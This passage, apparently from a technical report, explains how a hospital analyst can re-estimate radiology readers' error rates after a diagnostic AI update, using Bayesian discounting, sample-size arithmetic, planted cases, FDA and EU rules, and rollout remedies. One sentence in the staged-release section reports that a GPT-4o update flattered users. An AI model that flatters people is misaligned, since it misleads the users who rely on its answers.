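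Telling hospital readers that version 2 is right on 95% of scans might work quickly, judging by Lu and Yin's second experiment. But it could also do harm, because it would encourage them to accept more flags on every kind of scan, including follow-up scans, where version 2 is worse.

### Measuring professionals across an update

Neither driving study measured the same people's error rates before and after an update, and the medical studies didn't either. The endoscopy studies compared doctors with and without AI, and in the Scottish mammography study no reader saw the AI's output. Hatherley wrote in 2025 that researchers had paid little attention to how updating affects the decisions people make with these systems. The lag for professionals is therefore extrapolated from laboratory results, and 700 scans is a rough guess that could be several times too high or too low.

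A study measuring the lag in professional work would need to take readers who had used version 1 for months and move them to version 2 on randomly chosen dates. If three groups switched a month apart, the readers still on version 1 would show how much the error rate was changing for other reasons, such as new patients, staff shortages or growing familiarity. The researchers would record each reader's judgement before she saw the flag, her final report and, once it was known, the right answer. They could then calculate c and r for each week after the switch to see whether c jumps and how long it takes to settle.

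One hospital would produce too few wrong flags to detect a short lag. Detecting a rise in c from 0.30 to 0.45 takes about 160 wrong flags per version, and version 2 produces only 50 in 1,000 scans, so the researchers would need 3,200 scans. The hospital takes almost four months to read that many, and a short lag would be over by then. To see the first month clearly, the researchers would need at least four hospitals of this size, and probably more, because reports by the same reader tend to be similar.

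Researchers could speed this up by adding archived scans with known answers to the readers' lists, chosen so that version 2 gets more of them wrong. But readers learn faster when they see more mistakes, so adding too many of these scans would shorten the lag the study was meant to measure.

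## Deciding whether to keep, widen or re-measure the estimate

The hospital analyst can't wait for a study across four hospitals. Her risk assessment uses an HEP of 4.8% from version 1, but readers now work with version 2, and she needs a figure in the meantime. She can keep the old HEP, widen the range around it, combine the old data with the first new cases, or discard the old data and measure again.

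### What favours each choice

Keeping the HEP makes sense when the update has hardly changed the readers' situation. For example, a fully compatible version 2 would leave the total error rate (E) at 4.9% or less if readers treated each scan as before. An analyst who keeps an HEP should record the reason and the date, because an HEP can also remain unchanged when nobody has reviewed it.

Widening the estimate suits an analyst who knows the new version's accuracy but has few or no reports from readers using it. She can set limits on E because the wrong-advice acceptance rate (c) can't exceed 1. With 95% accuracy and a right-advice error rate (r) of 0.02, E is 3.4% if c stays at 0.30 and 6.9% if readers accept every wrong flag. Comparing the two versions' mistakes lowers the upper limit to 6.1%, so she can tell the hospital to expect between 340 and 610 wrong reports in 10,000 scans. If r rises,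 the upper limit rises by almost one percentage point for each percentage point increase in r.

A range that wide may still be enough. If the hospital could tolerate 700 wrong reports, every value in the range leads to the same decision, so getting a more precise figure would take time without changing that decision.

Combining old and new data helps when there are too few new cases to give a reliable estimate on their own and the old cases are still relevant. Starting again is better when the new cases clearly contradict the old ones, or when the old data describe a different task, for instance because version 1 showed a flag and version 2 shows a percentage. An analyst who starts again still needs a widened range to use until she has enough new data.

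### Discounting the old data

Suppose version 1 gave a wrong flag on 120 scans and readers accepted 36 of those flags, so c was 30%. In the first two weeks of version 2, the hospital reads 400 scans. The software wrongly flags 20 of them, and readers accept 12 of those flags, or 60%. Twenty cases is a small sample, but if c were still 30%, readers would accept 12 or more in only about 1 of every 200 samples of that size.

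A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each value of c before the new data arrive. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed building the prior from old data and discounting those data by raising their likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. The likelihood is how probable the old data would be for each possible value of c. At a power of 1 the old data count as much as the new, and at a power of 0 they don't count at all.

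For yes-or-no outcomes the arithmetic is simple. As *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* sets out for clinical trials, the power multiplies the old counts, so each old case counts as a fraction of a case. With w as the weight, and leaving out a weak starting prior worth a case or two, the estimate is:

c = (36w + 12) / (120w + 20)

The table shows three weights. The values of E assume 95% accuracy and an r of 0.02.

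| Weight on old data | Old cases count as | c | 95% interval for c | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 34% | 27% to 42% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 24 | 44% | 30% to 58% | 4.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 39% to 78% | 4.9% |

E was 4.8% before the update. Version 2 seems to have removed a quarter of the errors if the old data get full weight, and to have added a few if they get none. The update looks like an improvement at any weight above about 0.012, which is equivalent to counting one or two old cases. The full-weight row also has the narrowest interval, although its estimate conflicts with the new cases.

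The same thing happened in one of Ibrahim and Chen's examples. They analysed a trial of the drug AZT in 183 people with hereditary clotting disorders, using an earlier AZT trial with 823 people as the old data. The interval for the drug's effect included zero under four of the five weight settings they tried, and just excluded zero under the setting that gave the earlier trial the most weight. They found the intervals fairly stable under moderate changes in the weight, but recommend running several analyses with small and large weights rather than relying on a single setting.

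Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that best predicts the new data. With one unknown rate, such as c, it is:

w = 1 / (1 + 2ND)

N is the number of old cases, and D measures the distance between the old rate c₁ and the new rate c₂:

D = c₁ ln(c₁/c₂) + (1 − c₁) ln((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₂))

Old data make the estimate steadier but pull it toward the old rate, and the formula balances these two effects. If c has really gone from 30% to 39%, D is about 0.018, and the 120 old cases should get a weight of about 0.2. If it has gone to 60%, D is about 0.18 and the weight about 0.02, so the 120 cases count as fewer than three. Thousands more old cases wouldn't help, because in total they can never count as more than 1/(2D) cases, or 2.7 here. Using a large old data set that doesn't match at full weight gives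 a far worse estimate than using no old data.

The formula requires the new rate, which is what the analyst is trying to find. Her 20 cases are consistent with rates from 39% to 78%, and across that range the recommended weight falls from 0.2 to less than 0.01. However, Reznik calculates that using twice the best weight makes the predictions only slightly worse. The formula also considers only how accurate the predictions are. A hospital has more to lose from an HEP that is too low than from one that is too high, which is a reason to choose a weight at the low end.

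She could also estimate the weight from the data. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, show that this method can ignore the old data completely but can never pool them completely with the new data, even when the two agree. The method is cautious, but it wastes some good data.

Comparing the two versions' mistakes is probably her best guide to how much weight to give the old data. In the hospital example, 80% of version 2's mistakes are on scans that version 1 got right. None of the 120 old cases can resemble those, because version 1 gave no wrong flag there, so the old data bear only on the other 20%. Suppose that 16 of the 20 new cases are new mistakes, and that readers accepted 11 of these and one of the other four. Pooling the four with the 120 old cases gives an acceptance rate of 37/124, or 30%, and the overall estimate is 0.8 × 11/16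 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 61%. The old data hardly affect this estimate, but they would matter much more in an update where only 40% of the mistakes were new.

A hospital with records from several past versions can give each version's records their own weight. Ibrahim and Chen described this extension, and *hdbayes* (2025), a free package for the statistics program R, implements it. With any method, the analyst should choose the weights before she sees the new reports, because afterwards she will know which weight makes the update look good.

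### A replacement that is thought to be better

A vendor might argue that no new data are needed because version 2 is better than version 1, so the old HEP is a safe upper limit. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examined the equivalent argument for safety software, such as a reactor shutdown system. They ask what an assessor can claim about the new system's probability of failing when called on, if she knows the old system well and has a stated degree of confidence that the new one is no worse.

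In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend rather than a full prior distribution. The calculation then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. In one example, she is 99% sure that the old system fails in at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new system is 0.111, or one demand in nine. Her beliefs leave 11% of the probability unassigned, and the worst case assigns all of it to a new system that always fails.

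The worst case falls quickly at first, to 0.005 after 10 tests without a failure, and reaches 0.00104 after 1,000. In this example it never falls below 0.001, however many tests the system passes, because a new system exactly as good as the old limit is consistent with everything the assessor has said.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. They show that this seemingly cautious choice is too optimistic even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better, because a bad old system may have become a mediocre new one. Tests soon expose a bad system, but a mediocre one can pass many of them, so a clean record is weaker evidence than the old distribution would suggest. In one of their examples, the worst-case figure after 10,000 clean tests is 0.000138, while the old distribution would give about 0.000083.

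The result also applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment that people believe is no harder than the old one, the software equivalent of a distribution shift. The paper's example of misplaced confidence is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4.

The hospital analyst can likewise write down, as a separate number, how sure she is that the change did no harm. Her case is easier in one respect, because E is at most 6.9% with the accuracy and r she has assumed. If she is 90% sure that E is no higher than 4.8%, she can assign the remaining 10% to an error rate of 6.9% rather than 100%. Her worst-case expected E is therefore 0.9 × 4.8% + 0.1 × 6.9% = 5.0%. It would be about 5.9% if she were only 50% sure, and neither figure is alarming.

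The rest of the method is harder to carry over. The 90% has to be confidence in the readers and the software together. A better accuracy report supports only part of that, as the players with the incompatible update showed. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure when programmers are fixing faults, reasoning that fixes help more often than they harm. Nobody has shown that updates lower human error rates more often than they raise them. Littlewood and colleagues also say that their numbers are arbitrary and that they knew of no case in which anyone had put a figure on such confidence.

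Their calculations assume tests without a single failure. With an HEP near 5%, the chance that readers get through 100 scans without an error is less than 1%, so the hospital can't expect the clean record that lowers the worst case so quickly. The method also treats the failure probability as fixed during testing. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), for example, allows one test result to be related to another. But *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) still models failures as a Bernoulli process, in which every demand has the same chance of failure, and the error rate of readers who are getting used to version 2 isn't constant.

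### What a new measurement costs

For a 95% interval that extends a margin m on either side of the estimate of c, the number of wrong flags needed is:

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / m²

With c at 0.30 and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81. The table shows how many ordinary scans the hospital must read to collect enough wrong flags.

| Margin on c | Wrong flags needed | Scans if 10% of flags are wrong | Scans if 5% are wrong | Scans if 1% are wrong |
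|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 36 | 360 | 720 | 3,600 |
| ±10 points | 81 | 810 | 1,620 | 8,100 |
| ±5 points | 323 | 3,230 | 6,460 | 32,300 |

At 10,000 scans a year, it takes about two months to collect 1,620 scans and almost ten months to collect 8,100. Measuring whether people catch the software's mistakes becomes harder as the software improves.

An imprecise c has little effect on the total error rate E when the AI is rarely wrong. If 5% of flags are wrong, an error of 10 points in c changes E by half a point, and if 1% are wrong, by a tenth of a point. A hospital that cares only about the total can therefore accept a less precise c from a better model. But the imprecision is a serious problem when the rare mistakes are the dangerous ones. In the earlier example, the software wrongly reports "clear" on 7 scans in 1,000. Collecting 81 of those mistakes takes about 11,600 scans,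 or 14 months, not counting the wait for the right answers.

The calculation that gave 81 also treats every case as independent. Cases read by the same person tend to resemble each other, because some readers check more than others. If the correlation between two cases from one reader is 0.05, an estimate for readers in general needs about 140 wrong flags from the nine readers, or 2,800 scans if 5% of scans are wrongly flagged. For an estimate of only these nine readers, the analyst can ignore the correlation as long as each of them contributes a fair share of cases.

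She may need much less data if she asks only whether c is above the break-even value of 0.58. If c is still 0.30, about 24 wrong flags give her an 80% chance of ruling out 0.58, and the hospital produces that many in under three weeks. If c is 0.50, she would need about 300, but the two versions would be so close that the answer matters less.

### Planting wrong advice

The analyst could get her 81 cases sooner by adding archived scans with known answers and wrong flags to the readers' lists. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which puts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the pictures of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require it and that it helps to identify screeners who miss too much. They also found that some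 planted images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. Planted scans could have the same problem, because a reader who can recognise one will treat it differently.

Even test cases that perfectly copy real ones can change behaviour, because people search differently when targets are common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. A test in which half the scans show disease would therefore make readers look better at finding it than they are in the clinic.

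Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured how planted targets affect the search for real ones. Students looked for particular letters among similar shapes, and most displays contained no target. The researchers then added displays that always contained one. In the last of four experiments, students found 74.4% of the targets on the ordinary displays when the block included the added displays and 68.7% when it didn't.

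The gain depended on what the researchers had planted. In an experiment with two target letters, a letter that never appeared in the planted displays showed no gain. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. The gain did not depend on telling students afterwards that a display had contained a target. Becker and colleagues conclude that the planted displays worked mainly by making targets seem more common.

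The same effect that helps an airport keep its screeners alert biases an analyst's measurement of c in the unsafe direction. Readers who see more wrong flags than usual will check more, so the c she measures will be lower than the c that applies once the planting stops. In the letter experiment, misses fell by about a fifth, from 31.3% to 25.6%. If planting reduced a true c of 0.30 in the same proportion, she would measure about 0.25 and report an E of 3.1% instead of 3.4%.

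The actual bias could be larger or smaller, because letters on a screen are much simpler than scans and the students had no software advising them. The bias probably grows with the amount of planting, which makes the method least reliable when wrong flags are rare, and that is when the analyst needs it most. To collect 81 wrong flags in 810 scans, she has to double the share of wrong flags if it is normally 5%, but raise it tenfold if it is normally 1%.

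She could check for the bias by planting cases at different rates for different groups of readers, but detecting a fall in c from 0.30 to 0.25 takes about 1,250 wrong flags in each group, which no single hospital could manage. Treating a c estimated from planted cases as a lower limit is more realistic.

Planted cases are more trustworthy for comparing kinds of mistake than for setting the level of c. If readers accept 70% of planted wrong flags on follow-up scans and 20% on others, the analyst learns that follow-up scans need closer study, even if both figures are somewhat low. She should draw the planted cases from version 2's actual mistakes, in about the same proportions, so that readers don't become alert to only one kind. She must plant flags only on archived scans, because a wrong flag on a current patient's scan could harm that patient.

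### Just after the update, or later

In the first weeks after the model changes, readers still act on their beliefs about version 1. The error rate measured then may differ from the rate some months later, when readers have adjusted as far as they ever do, by enough to change the decision. "Some months" is a rough guess at how long adjustment takes in professional work.

Suppose E is 5.9% for the first four months and 3.4% afterwards. The average over a full year is 4.2%, which is below version 1's 4.8%. An analyst who measured E only in the first month might advise the hospital to reject a version that would have reduced errors over the year. Measuring only in month six would miss the period when patients were most at risk. If the vendor replaced every version after four months, E would stay near 5.9% and never fall to 3.4%.

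Measuring early and again later is therefore best if the version will last. Otherwise, the early measurement is enough. An average over the whole period is less useful, since it describes neither the first month nor the last. The early figure will be imprecise, because the hospital reads about 830 scans a month, and the 42 or so wrong flags among them give a margin of about 14 points on c.

If the analyst learns of a silent update two months late but can find its date, she can still calculate c for the first weeks as the right answers come in, because the hospital's records contain each flag and each report. This doesn't work if the vendor's software overwrites old flags when it reprocesses stored scans, so the hospital should save each flag as the reader saw it.

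A later measurement will also include any carelessness readers have learned since. If c is higher after a year than after six months and the software hasn't changed, the lag can't be the reason for the increase.

### A decision procedure

The steps below use the hospital's numbers and an assumed upper limit of 5.5% for E, or 550 wrong reports in 10,000 scans. Analysts in other fields would use their own limits, and a contract or regulation may require a new assessment regardless of the numbers.

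1. **Date the change and mark the affected steps.** The analyst records what changed and when, and marks the steps in the risk assessment where someone uses the software's advice. The other HEPs stay as they are.

2. **Run both versions on the same recent scans.** This gives the new accuracy, here 95%, and shows how many of version 2's mistakes are new and on which kinds of scan. If the software hasn't changed but the patients have, she compares old and recent scans instead.

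3. **Calculate the range for E.** The low end assumes that readers treat the new mistakes like the old ones, and the high end that they accept new wrong flags as readily as right ones. For the hospital, the range is 3.4% to 6.1%. If an update might also have changed how often readers override right flags, she should raise the high end to allow for it.

4. **Compare the range with the limit.** If the whole range is below the limit, she can keep the old HEP if it lies within the range, record the wider range beside it, and stop. If the whole range is above the limit, the hospital has a reason to go back to version 1 if it can. Here the limit lies inside the range, so she has to measure. In the meantime, the risk assessment should use 6.1%.

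5. **Find the value of c that would break the limit.** This is (0.055 − 0.95 × 0.02) / 0.05, or 0.72. She now has a specific question, which is whether readers accept more than 72% of version 2's wrong flags.

6. **Count the first wrong flags and try several weights.** After two weeks, readers have accepted 12 of 20. E is between 3.6% and 4.9% depending on the weight, so every weight puts the estimate under the limit. But with no weight on the old data, the interval for c runs up to 78%, which is above 72%. She can't stop yet, and since the new cases contradict the old ones, she drops the old ones.

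7. **Continue until the interval clears the limit.** Suppose that after two months and 1,620 scans, readers have accepted 37 of 81 wrong flags, or 46%. The interval for c is now 35% to 57%. E is 4.2%, and after allowing for the uncertainty in r as well, its interval is about 3.3% to 5.0%. She replaces 6.1% with the new estimate and its interval in the risk assessment.

8. **Measure again once readers have had time to adjust.** If version 2 is still in use after six months or so, she repeats the count on recent scans. If version 3 arrives first, she returns to step 1, with version 2's cases as the old data.

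## Releasing an update: rules and ways to limit disruption

How much version 2 disrupts the readers depends partly on how the vendor builds and releases it. It also depends on what evidence the regulator requires from the vendor before a changed product reaches patients.

### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, software that flags disease on scans is generally a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Congress added an exception in December 2022. If the FDA has authorised a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in that plan without a new submission.

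The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The current version, issued in August 2025 under the same title, keeps these three parts. The guidance is a recommendation, but an authorised plan has legal force. Under the 2024 text, a manufacturer that departs from its plan would generally be selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, which the FDA can seize.

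Typical changes in such a plan include retraining on more data to improve accuracy, accepting scans from a new make of scanner, and improving performance for one group of patients. The FDA recommends that manufacturers set pass marks in advance, test each new version against both the original and the most recent one, and hold back any change that fails.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping the share of real emergencies it catches within a set margin of the original's. The retrained model meets this condition, so the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases it without a new submission. Measuring the margin from the original version is a good safeguard, because small losses could add up if each update were compared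 only with the previous one.

But the test covers only the software. Suppose the hospital's vendor had a similar plan with a margin of two points. Version 1 catches 90% of diseased scans and flags 5% of healthy ones. An update catches 88.5% and flags 3%, so its drop in detection is within the margin. If 7% of scans show disease, the software would miss about 8 diseased scans in 1,000 instead of 7, and 69% of its "suspicious" flags would be right, up from 58%. Readers learn mostly from biopsies of suspicious scans, so the software would seem better to them. If they then accepted half of its wrong "clear" results instead of 30%, they would miss about 4 diseased scans in 1,000 instead of 2. The acceptance rates are invented, but testing the software alone could not rule them out.

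An appendix to the 2024 text lists questions for manufacturers to consider. Several would be useful to the hospital analyst:

- Will users see which version produced an output?
- Can they read the new labelling before an update, or opt out of it?
- Can the manufacturer return devices to the previous version?
- How will it track misdiagnoses that the device partly caused but that don't count as adverse events?

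She can ask the vendor the same questions before the hospital buys. The FDA also recommends that the public summary of an authorised device describe the planned changes, the tests they must pass and how users will hear about them. She could therefore know what kinds of update to expect before any arrive, though the vendor may leave trade secrets out of the summary.

### When a changed algorithm needs a test with users

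The FDA has separate guidance on human factors, meaning how people use a device and what mistakes they make with it. It covers how much evidence on this a manufacturer should submit, and the agency has applied it since 1 August 2026. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, two members of the FDA's human factors team, explain the steps for a modified device:

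1. Does the change affect the user interface, the intended users, uses or setting, the training or the labelling? If not, the device is in Category 1, and the manufacturer submits only a conclusion and a short summary.
2. If so, does it create or affect a "critical task", one that could cause serious harm if someone did it wrongly or not at all? If not, the device is in Category 2, and the manufacturer explains why it is submitting no new test with users.
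3. If so, do the interface's complexity, its record of use errors and the existing safeguards call for new test data? If they do, the device is in Category 3, and the manufacturer submits a full report with a new test. Otherwise it is in Category 2.

Their example for Category 1 is software that detects lesions in the gut, where the detection algorithm changes but the interface stays the same. The two-paragraph sample statement for the manufacturer to submit ends with an explanation that it includes no new test data. Replacing the monochrome screen of an infusion pump's programmer with a colour touch screen puts the pump in Category 3.

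So the FDA does not expect a new test with users just because accuracy changes while the screen stays the same. The hospital's version 2, which raised the error rate from 4.8% to 5.9% in one of the earlier scenarios, would probably fall into Category 1.

A manufacturer could follow the same steps and reach a different answer. Under a change control plan it may have to update the performance figures in the labelling, which would take it to step 2. Deciding whether to override a flag is arguably a critical task, and an update that moves mistakes to scans that readers no longer check makes that task harder. The steps allow this argument, but the FDA reaches the opposite conclusion in its own example.

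The category determines only what the manufacturer submits. Fiala and Maiorana confirmed that a Category 1 device faces the same standard of testing as a similar Category 3 device. Manufacturers should follow their own procedures in deciding when to test with users, and the FDA recommends keeping the results whether or not they submit them. The hospital can therefore ask the vendor whether it tested version 2 with readers. The FDA's companion guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), covers how to do such testing.

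The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes. "High-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices, must pass a check against the Act's requirements, called a conformity assessment, before sale. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An unplanned fall in accuracy could therefore lead to a new assessment. For systems that go on learning after sale, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The requirements cover accuracy and human oversight, but a new assessment does not necessarily measure how often readers accept wrong advice. The EU is still phasing in the duties for high-risk systems.

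Neither set of rules provides a new value of c or r for the analyst, so an update can comply with both and still leave her old estimate wrong.

### Update opacity

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same case. This differs from the ordinary difficulty of understanding an AI model. Someone who starts with version 2 may not understand its flags either, but she has no expectations from version 1 to correct. Hatherley thinks the problem is worst for users who knew the old version well and were confident in it.

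Hatherley considers the objection that this is a double standard, because human experts and medical guidelines also change without everyone learning why. He replies that people can ask a radiologist about a change in advice, that small changes in what a person knows seldom alter their advice dramatically, and that one model can affect far more decisions than one expert. He accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble outside AI too, as when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic and many doctors lost trust in it.

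Many tools already explain a model's outputs, for example by highlighting the part of an image that most influenced a flag. Hatherley objects to these explanations as a remedy for disruption from updates because they cover only the current version and approximate the model's reasoning. He cites work in which such tools produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. "Bi-factual" explanations would help more because they show why version 2 flagged a patient when version 1 cleared a similar one. Few researchers have worked on these, and Hatherley expects them to have the same weaknesses and to add to the reader's mental load.

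Hatherley suggests that the best option for now may often be an interpretable model, simple enough for people to follow from input to output. Such models may be less accurate, though researchers disagree about how often. He argues that a less accurate model could still give better results if people work with it better. He rightly leaves that as an open empirical question, because he offers an argument and no experiment. Wang and Yin's experiments are not encouraging, since changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model.

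Knowing where the new mistakes are affects the HEP more than knowing why they occur. A reader who knows that version 2 is worse on follow-up scans can check those scans more carefully without understanding the model. Update opacity hinders her mainly when nobody tells her where the model got worse. Some of the remedies below keep the mistakes in the same kinds of cases as before, some tell readers which cases now have them, and others give readers more time and practice.

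### Training that penalises new errors

A developer can train the new model to avoid mistakes the old one didn't make. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

training loss = L + λD

L is the ordinary loss. D, called dissonance, measures how badly the new model does on the cases the old model got right, and λ sets the weight given to D. In the simplest version, D is the ordinary loss summed over only those cases. With λ at 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right then counts twice as much as a mistake on any other case.

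Suppose the software can't tell apart 100 scans that a human reader could. Sixty show disease and 40 don't. Version 1 labeled all 100 clear, so it was right on 40. After ordinary retraining, the new model would label them all suspicious and be right on 60, with 40 new mistakes. With the penalty, each of the 40 healthy scans counts 1 + λ times. Once λ is above 0.5, they outweigh the 60 diseased scans, and the new model still labels all 100 clear. It makes no new mistakes but is right on 20 fewer scans than the model retrained without the penalty.

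Which model is better depends on whether readers have learned the new model's mistakes. If readers accept 30% of the old mistakes, the compatible model leads to 18 wrong reports on these scans. The more accurate model leads to 39 if readers accept its new wrong flags as readily as right ones, and 12 once they have learned to accept only 30%. These counts leave out about one error on right flags in each case. The penalty is more useful when a vendor updates often, because readers never have time to learn each version's mistakes. When a version stays in use for years, the more accurate model is likely to be better.

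Microsoft describes tests on real data from three high-stakes prediction tasks, in which researchers raised λ step by step and plotted performance against compatibility. The curves were generally flatter in their first half, so a developer could remove some of the new errors with little loss of accuracy. Further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more.

These tests involved no people. In the box-sorting game that showed the harm from incompatible updates, the researchers designed the AI's mistakes by hand. Together the two results make a good case for the method, but they don't show that a model trained with the penalty lowers professionals' error rate.

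Hatherley raises two objections. First, the penalty limits how far an update can correct for changed cases, even though that may be the purpose of the update. If the hospital's patients have changed, protecting version 1's right answers on old scans could preserve patterns that no longer suit the new ones. Second, the method needs cases with known answers, and some conditions have no agreed test. His example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

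Only the vendor can train the model this way, but the hospital can ask for the compatibility score for each kind of scan. The vendor should calculate it against the version the readers have been using, which isn't the vendor's most recent one if the hospital skipped an update.

### Telling readers what changed

The easiest remedy is to notify users. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users about differences in performance, changes in the inputs a device accepts and known problems that the update addressed. It also recommends that the labelling describe only changes already in the user's version, since a list of planned improvements could mislead them.

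A useful notice lists the kinds of scan on which version 2 makes new mistakes, as well as its overall accuracy. In the earlier example, version 2 made 40 of its 50 mistakes on follow-up scans, and readers accepted 37 of those 40. If a notice led them to accept only 30% of these mistakes, the same share as on other scans, they would accept 12, which would mean 25 fewer wrong reports per 1,000 scans.

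Warned readers would also reject some correct flags. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 scans are follow-ups, 360 of those have correct flags, and the warning raises the error rate on those 360 from 2% to 5%. That adds about 11 wrong reports, but the total still falls from 59 to 45, below the 48 that readers produced with version 1. The warning would do more harm than good only if it raised the error rate on correct flags by about seven percentage points or more.

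Hatherley calls these notices "update cards" and doubts that they would help much, because they describe the model in general and don't explain any particular output. Developers also often fail to revise their documentation, and a card for a model that changes every other day would be impractical to write and tiring to read. The objections about effort are strong, but the one about general information is weaker, because a card that names follow-up scans gives readers something to act on even if it doesn't explain individual flags.

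The evidence on whether readers would act on a vendor's notice is indirect. Lu and Yin's participants adjusted their reliance to a stated accuracy, but they were not experts, and the accuracy was a single number for the whole model. The review of complacency cited earlier gives less reason to expect instructions to work. An analyst shouldn't lower her estimate of c just because the vendor sent a good notice.

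### Showing both versions' flags

For a few months after an update, the hospital could run both versions and show readers both flags. In the cross-tabulation of 1,000 scans, version 1 was right on 40 scans that version 2 got wrong, and version 2 was right on 90 that version 1 got wrong. Because each scan has only two possible answers, the versions disagree on those 130 scans and agree on the other 870.

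| | Scans | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions give the same flag | 870 | 860 (98.9%) | 10 |
| The versions give different flags | 130 | 90 (69%) | 40 |

The two versions therefore disagree on 13% of the scans, and those scans contain 80% of version 2's mistakes. Readers would only need to look harder when the flags differ, without knowing how the model changed.

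The benefit depends on how well readers settle the disagreements. Suppose they get 20% of the 130 disputed scans wrong. On the rest, they accept 8 of the 10 shared mistakes and make errors on 2% of the 860 correct flags. They would then write 26 + 8 + 17 = 51 wrong reports, compared with 59 when they see version 2 alone. The display helps only if readers get fewer than about 26% of the disputed scans wrong, which is somewhat better than the 31% they would get wrong by always siding with version 2.

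Hatherley's concern about mental load applies here because readers have one more disagreement to resolve when the flags conflict. Running two versions also costs more, and comparing them is less useful if the patient population has changed and version 1 has become unreliable.

Reading both flags together also changes the task, so an error rate measured in those months applies only to readers who see two flags. The analyst would need a separate error rate for the months that follow.

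The hospital can also rerun earlier scans on version 2. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider rerunning earlier patients' data on an updated model and telling users if the results differ in clinically important ways. Over a year of 10,000 scans, version 2 would correct 900 of version 1's flags, about 270 of which readers had accepted. It would also contradict about 390 correct reports. The hospital would thus have about 660 reports to re-examine, about 270 of them wrong. At its usual pace, that would take three and a half weeks of reading, which seems well worthwhile if some of those patients have untreated disease.

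### Staged release

In a staged release, a few users get the new version first and the others get it later if nothing goes wrong. If three of the hospital's nine readers switched to version 2 for the first month, they would read about 280 scans with it. If their error rate was 5.9% instead of 4.8%, they would write about 3 extra wrong reports, compared with about 9 if all nine readers switched.

However, three readers would also produce less evidence, because they would see only about 14 wrong flags in that month. Even if they accepted 80% of them, the margin of error on c would be about 20 points, so the analyst couldn't be confident that c was above the break-even of 0.58. She would probably have to run the first stage for several months.

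A vendor can get a more precise estimate. If it supplies 40 hospitals of this size and releases version 2 to four of them, those four will produce about 166 wrong flags in a month. The margin of error is then about six points, or somewhat more because reports by the same reader tend to be similar. But the vendor can use the reports only if the hospitals share them, along with the right answers.

The gap between stages has to be longer than the time it takes for a problem to show. OpenAI recognised the problem with its flattering GPT-4o update only after the two-day rollout had ended, so releasing it in stages protected nobody. At the hospital, biopsies take three weeks and missed disease may not come to light for a year, and no vendor will wait that long between stages. A staged release therefore works well for catching false alarms and readers' complaints, but the vendor has to test the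 update on archived scans beforehand to find extra missed disease.

During the release, the department uses two versions at once. The analyst needs the version number saved with every flag, or she will calculate a single error rate for both versions combined. Readers need to see the number too, because a colleague's story about a bad flag is misleading if the flag came from the other version.

The hospital should also agree with the vendor in advance on what would trigger a return to version 1. Going back stops the new mistakes, even if readers stay wary for a while afterwards.

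### Retraining the readers

The 2024 text also mentions updated training for users where appropriate. General training on the dangers of trusting software has a poor record, but practice on version 2's mistakes could work better because it gives readers feedback they seldom get at work. In the earlier example, a hospital reader waited seven and a half months for 35 cases with feedback. If she practiced on archived scans and saw the right answer straight after each report, she could do 35 in a session or two.

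Readers need more training to learn where version 2 makes mistakes than to learn how many it makes. In a random set of 100 scans, there would be only about 4 that version 1 got right and version 2 gets wrong. Trainers would have to include more of these scans, but readers might then think version 2 is worse than it is and override too many correct flags. Telling readers the real proportion should help, though people often judge by what they have seen.

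The box-sorting game supports the idea of practice with feedback, although its players had a much simpler pattern to learn than a vague tendency to misread scars. The hospital should use different scans for training and for measuring c, and shouldn't measure c in the same week as the training, when the practice is still fresh.

### Keeping the old version

The surest way to avoid disruption is not to update the model. Readers can keep their habits, and the old HEP stays valid as long as the cases stay the same. But cases usually change, and a frozen model can lose accuracy as they do, which is why researchers recommend regular updates.

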